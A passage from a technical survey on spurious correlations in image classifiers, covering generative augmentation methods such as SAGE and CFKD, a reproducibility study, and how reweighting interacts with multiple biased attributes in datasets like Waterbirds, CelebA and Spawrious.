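If counterexamples are rare, it may be possible to create more. Adding about 20,000 images of blond men to CelebA would make hair colour independent of sex. Waterbirds would need about 4,300 new images to bring both minority groups up to the size of the majority group in the same class. Duplicating existing images would change the mutual information by the same amount, but new images are harder for a model to memorise.

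SAGE, Luo and colleagues' method, generates images without using group labels. It clusters the images in each class using features from a pretrained image encoder, then adjusts the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate each cluster. The generator produces as many images as the dataset contains, with more from the smaller clusters. SAGE then retrains the classifier's last layer on a second generated set, with equal numbers of images from each cluster.

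| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | not shown |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.9% | 88.9% | not shown |

SAGE comes within about three points of the methods that use group labels on the first two datasets and beats deep feature reweighting on MetaShift. Its main assumption is that clusters reflect the attribute. A small cluster may instead consist of birds in an unusual pose or light, and generating more of those images would not weaken the dependence. SAGE also clusters each class separately, so if the training set contained no waterbirds on land, it would have no examples from which to generate more.

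Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) can fill an empty group. It starts from a biased network and, for each training image, generates a slightly altered version that changes the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the background changed from land to water, the bird is still a landbird, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. These images tend to fall into the minority groups because the network gets them wrong. After retraining, the procedure can be repeated.

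The 2026 *Reproducibility study* compared CFKD with group DRO, deep feature reweighting and two methods that suppress the attribute's direction in a network's features. It used small datasets with very strong correlations, and counterexamples were as rare in validation as in training. The methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently.

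The study's design favoured CFKD. CFKD's teacher could be a network without the bias, which supplies knowledge that the training set lacks. The study also applied group DRO to an already biased network, although group DRO normally runs from the start of training. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, had also helped to develop CFKD earlier. These concerns apply less to the study's practical findings. The validation set had too few minority examples for the researchers to choose settings or compare models reliably. An automatic tool that groups images by the regions a network relies on often failed to recover the groups when the features were complex or the minority was very small.

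### More than one attribute

Most of these methods target one named attribute, but real data may have several. Suppose that water backgrounds match the label 95% of the time and a blue tint matches it 90% of the time, independently of the background within each class. For a learner that already uses the background, the tint adds only 0.12 bits of information about the label. Once independence weights remove the background's association with the label, the tint provides its full 0.53 bits. The background had also slowed the learning of the tint by the same factor of 0.19 as the core feature. Balancing the background speeds up the learning of both, so the network may switch from the background to the tint as its shortcut.

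The outcome depends on how the attributes are related and on the remedy. If the tint matches the background 90% of the time in both classes, it adds no information about the label for a learner that sees the background. Deleting the background from the representation but leaving the tint makes the tint useful, because it matches the label 86% of the time. Weighting the examples so that the background is independent of the label avoids this problem, because the tint then becomes independent of the label too.

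Weights can also strengthen an association that was previously negligible. Suppose λ = 0.95 and half of the images of waterbirds on land come from one photographer, whose watermark appears nowhere else. The watermark is on 1.25% of all images, and its mutual information with the label is 0.013 bits. Each of these images gets a weight of 10, which raises the watermark's share of the data to 12.5% and its mutual information with the label to 0.14 bits.

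Balancing several attributes together avoids these effects but quickly shrinks the effective sample size. If two attributes each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently within each class, both disagree with it in only 0.25% of examples. Balancing one of them reduces the effective sample size to 19% of the data, and giving all eight groups equal weight reduces it to 0.19², or 3.6%.

Liu and colleagues tested a related case with Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds in which several breeds share several backgrounds and the test set pairs breeds with backgrounds they never appear against in training. On the hardest version, worst-group accuracy was 50.7% with ERM, 49.9% with group DRO, 54.1% with deep feature reweighting and 79.9% with SupER. Giving small groups more weight produced the same accuracy as ERM, probably because the training groups were already equal in size.
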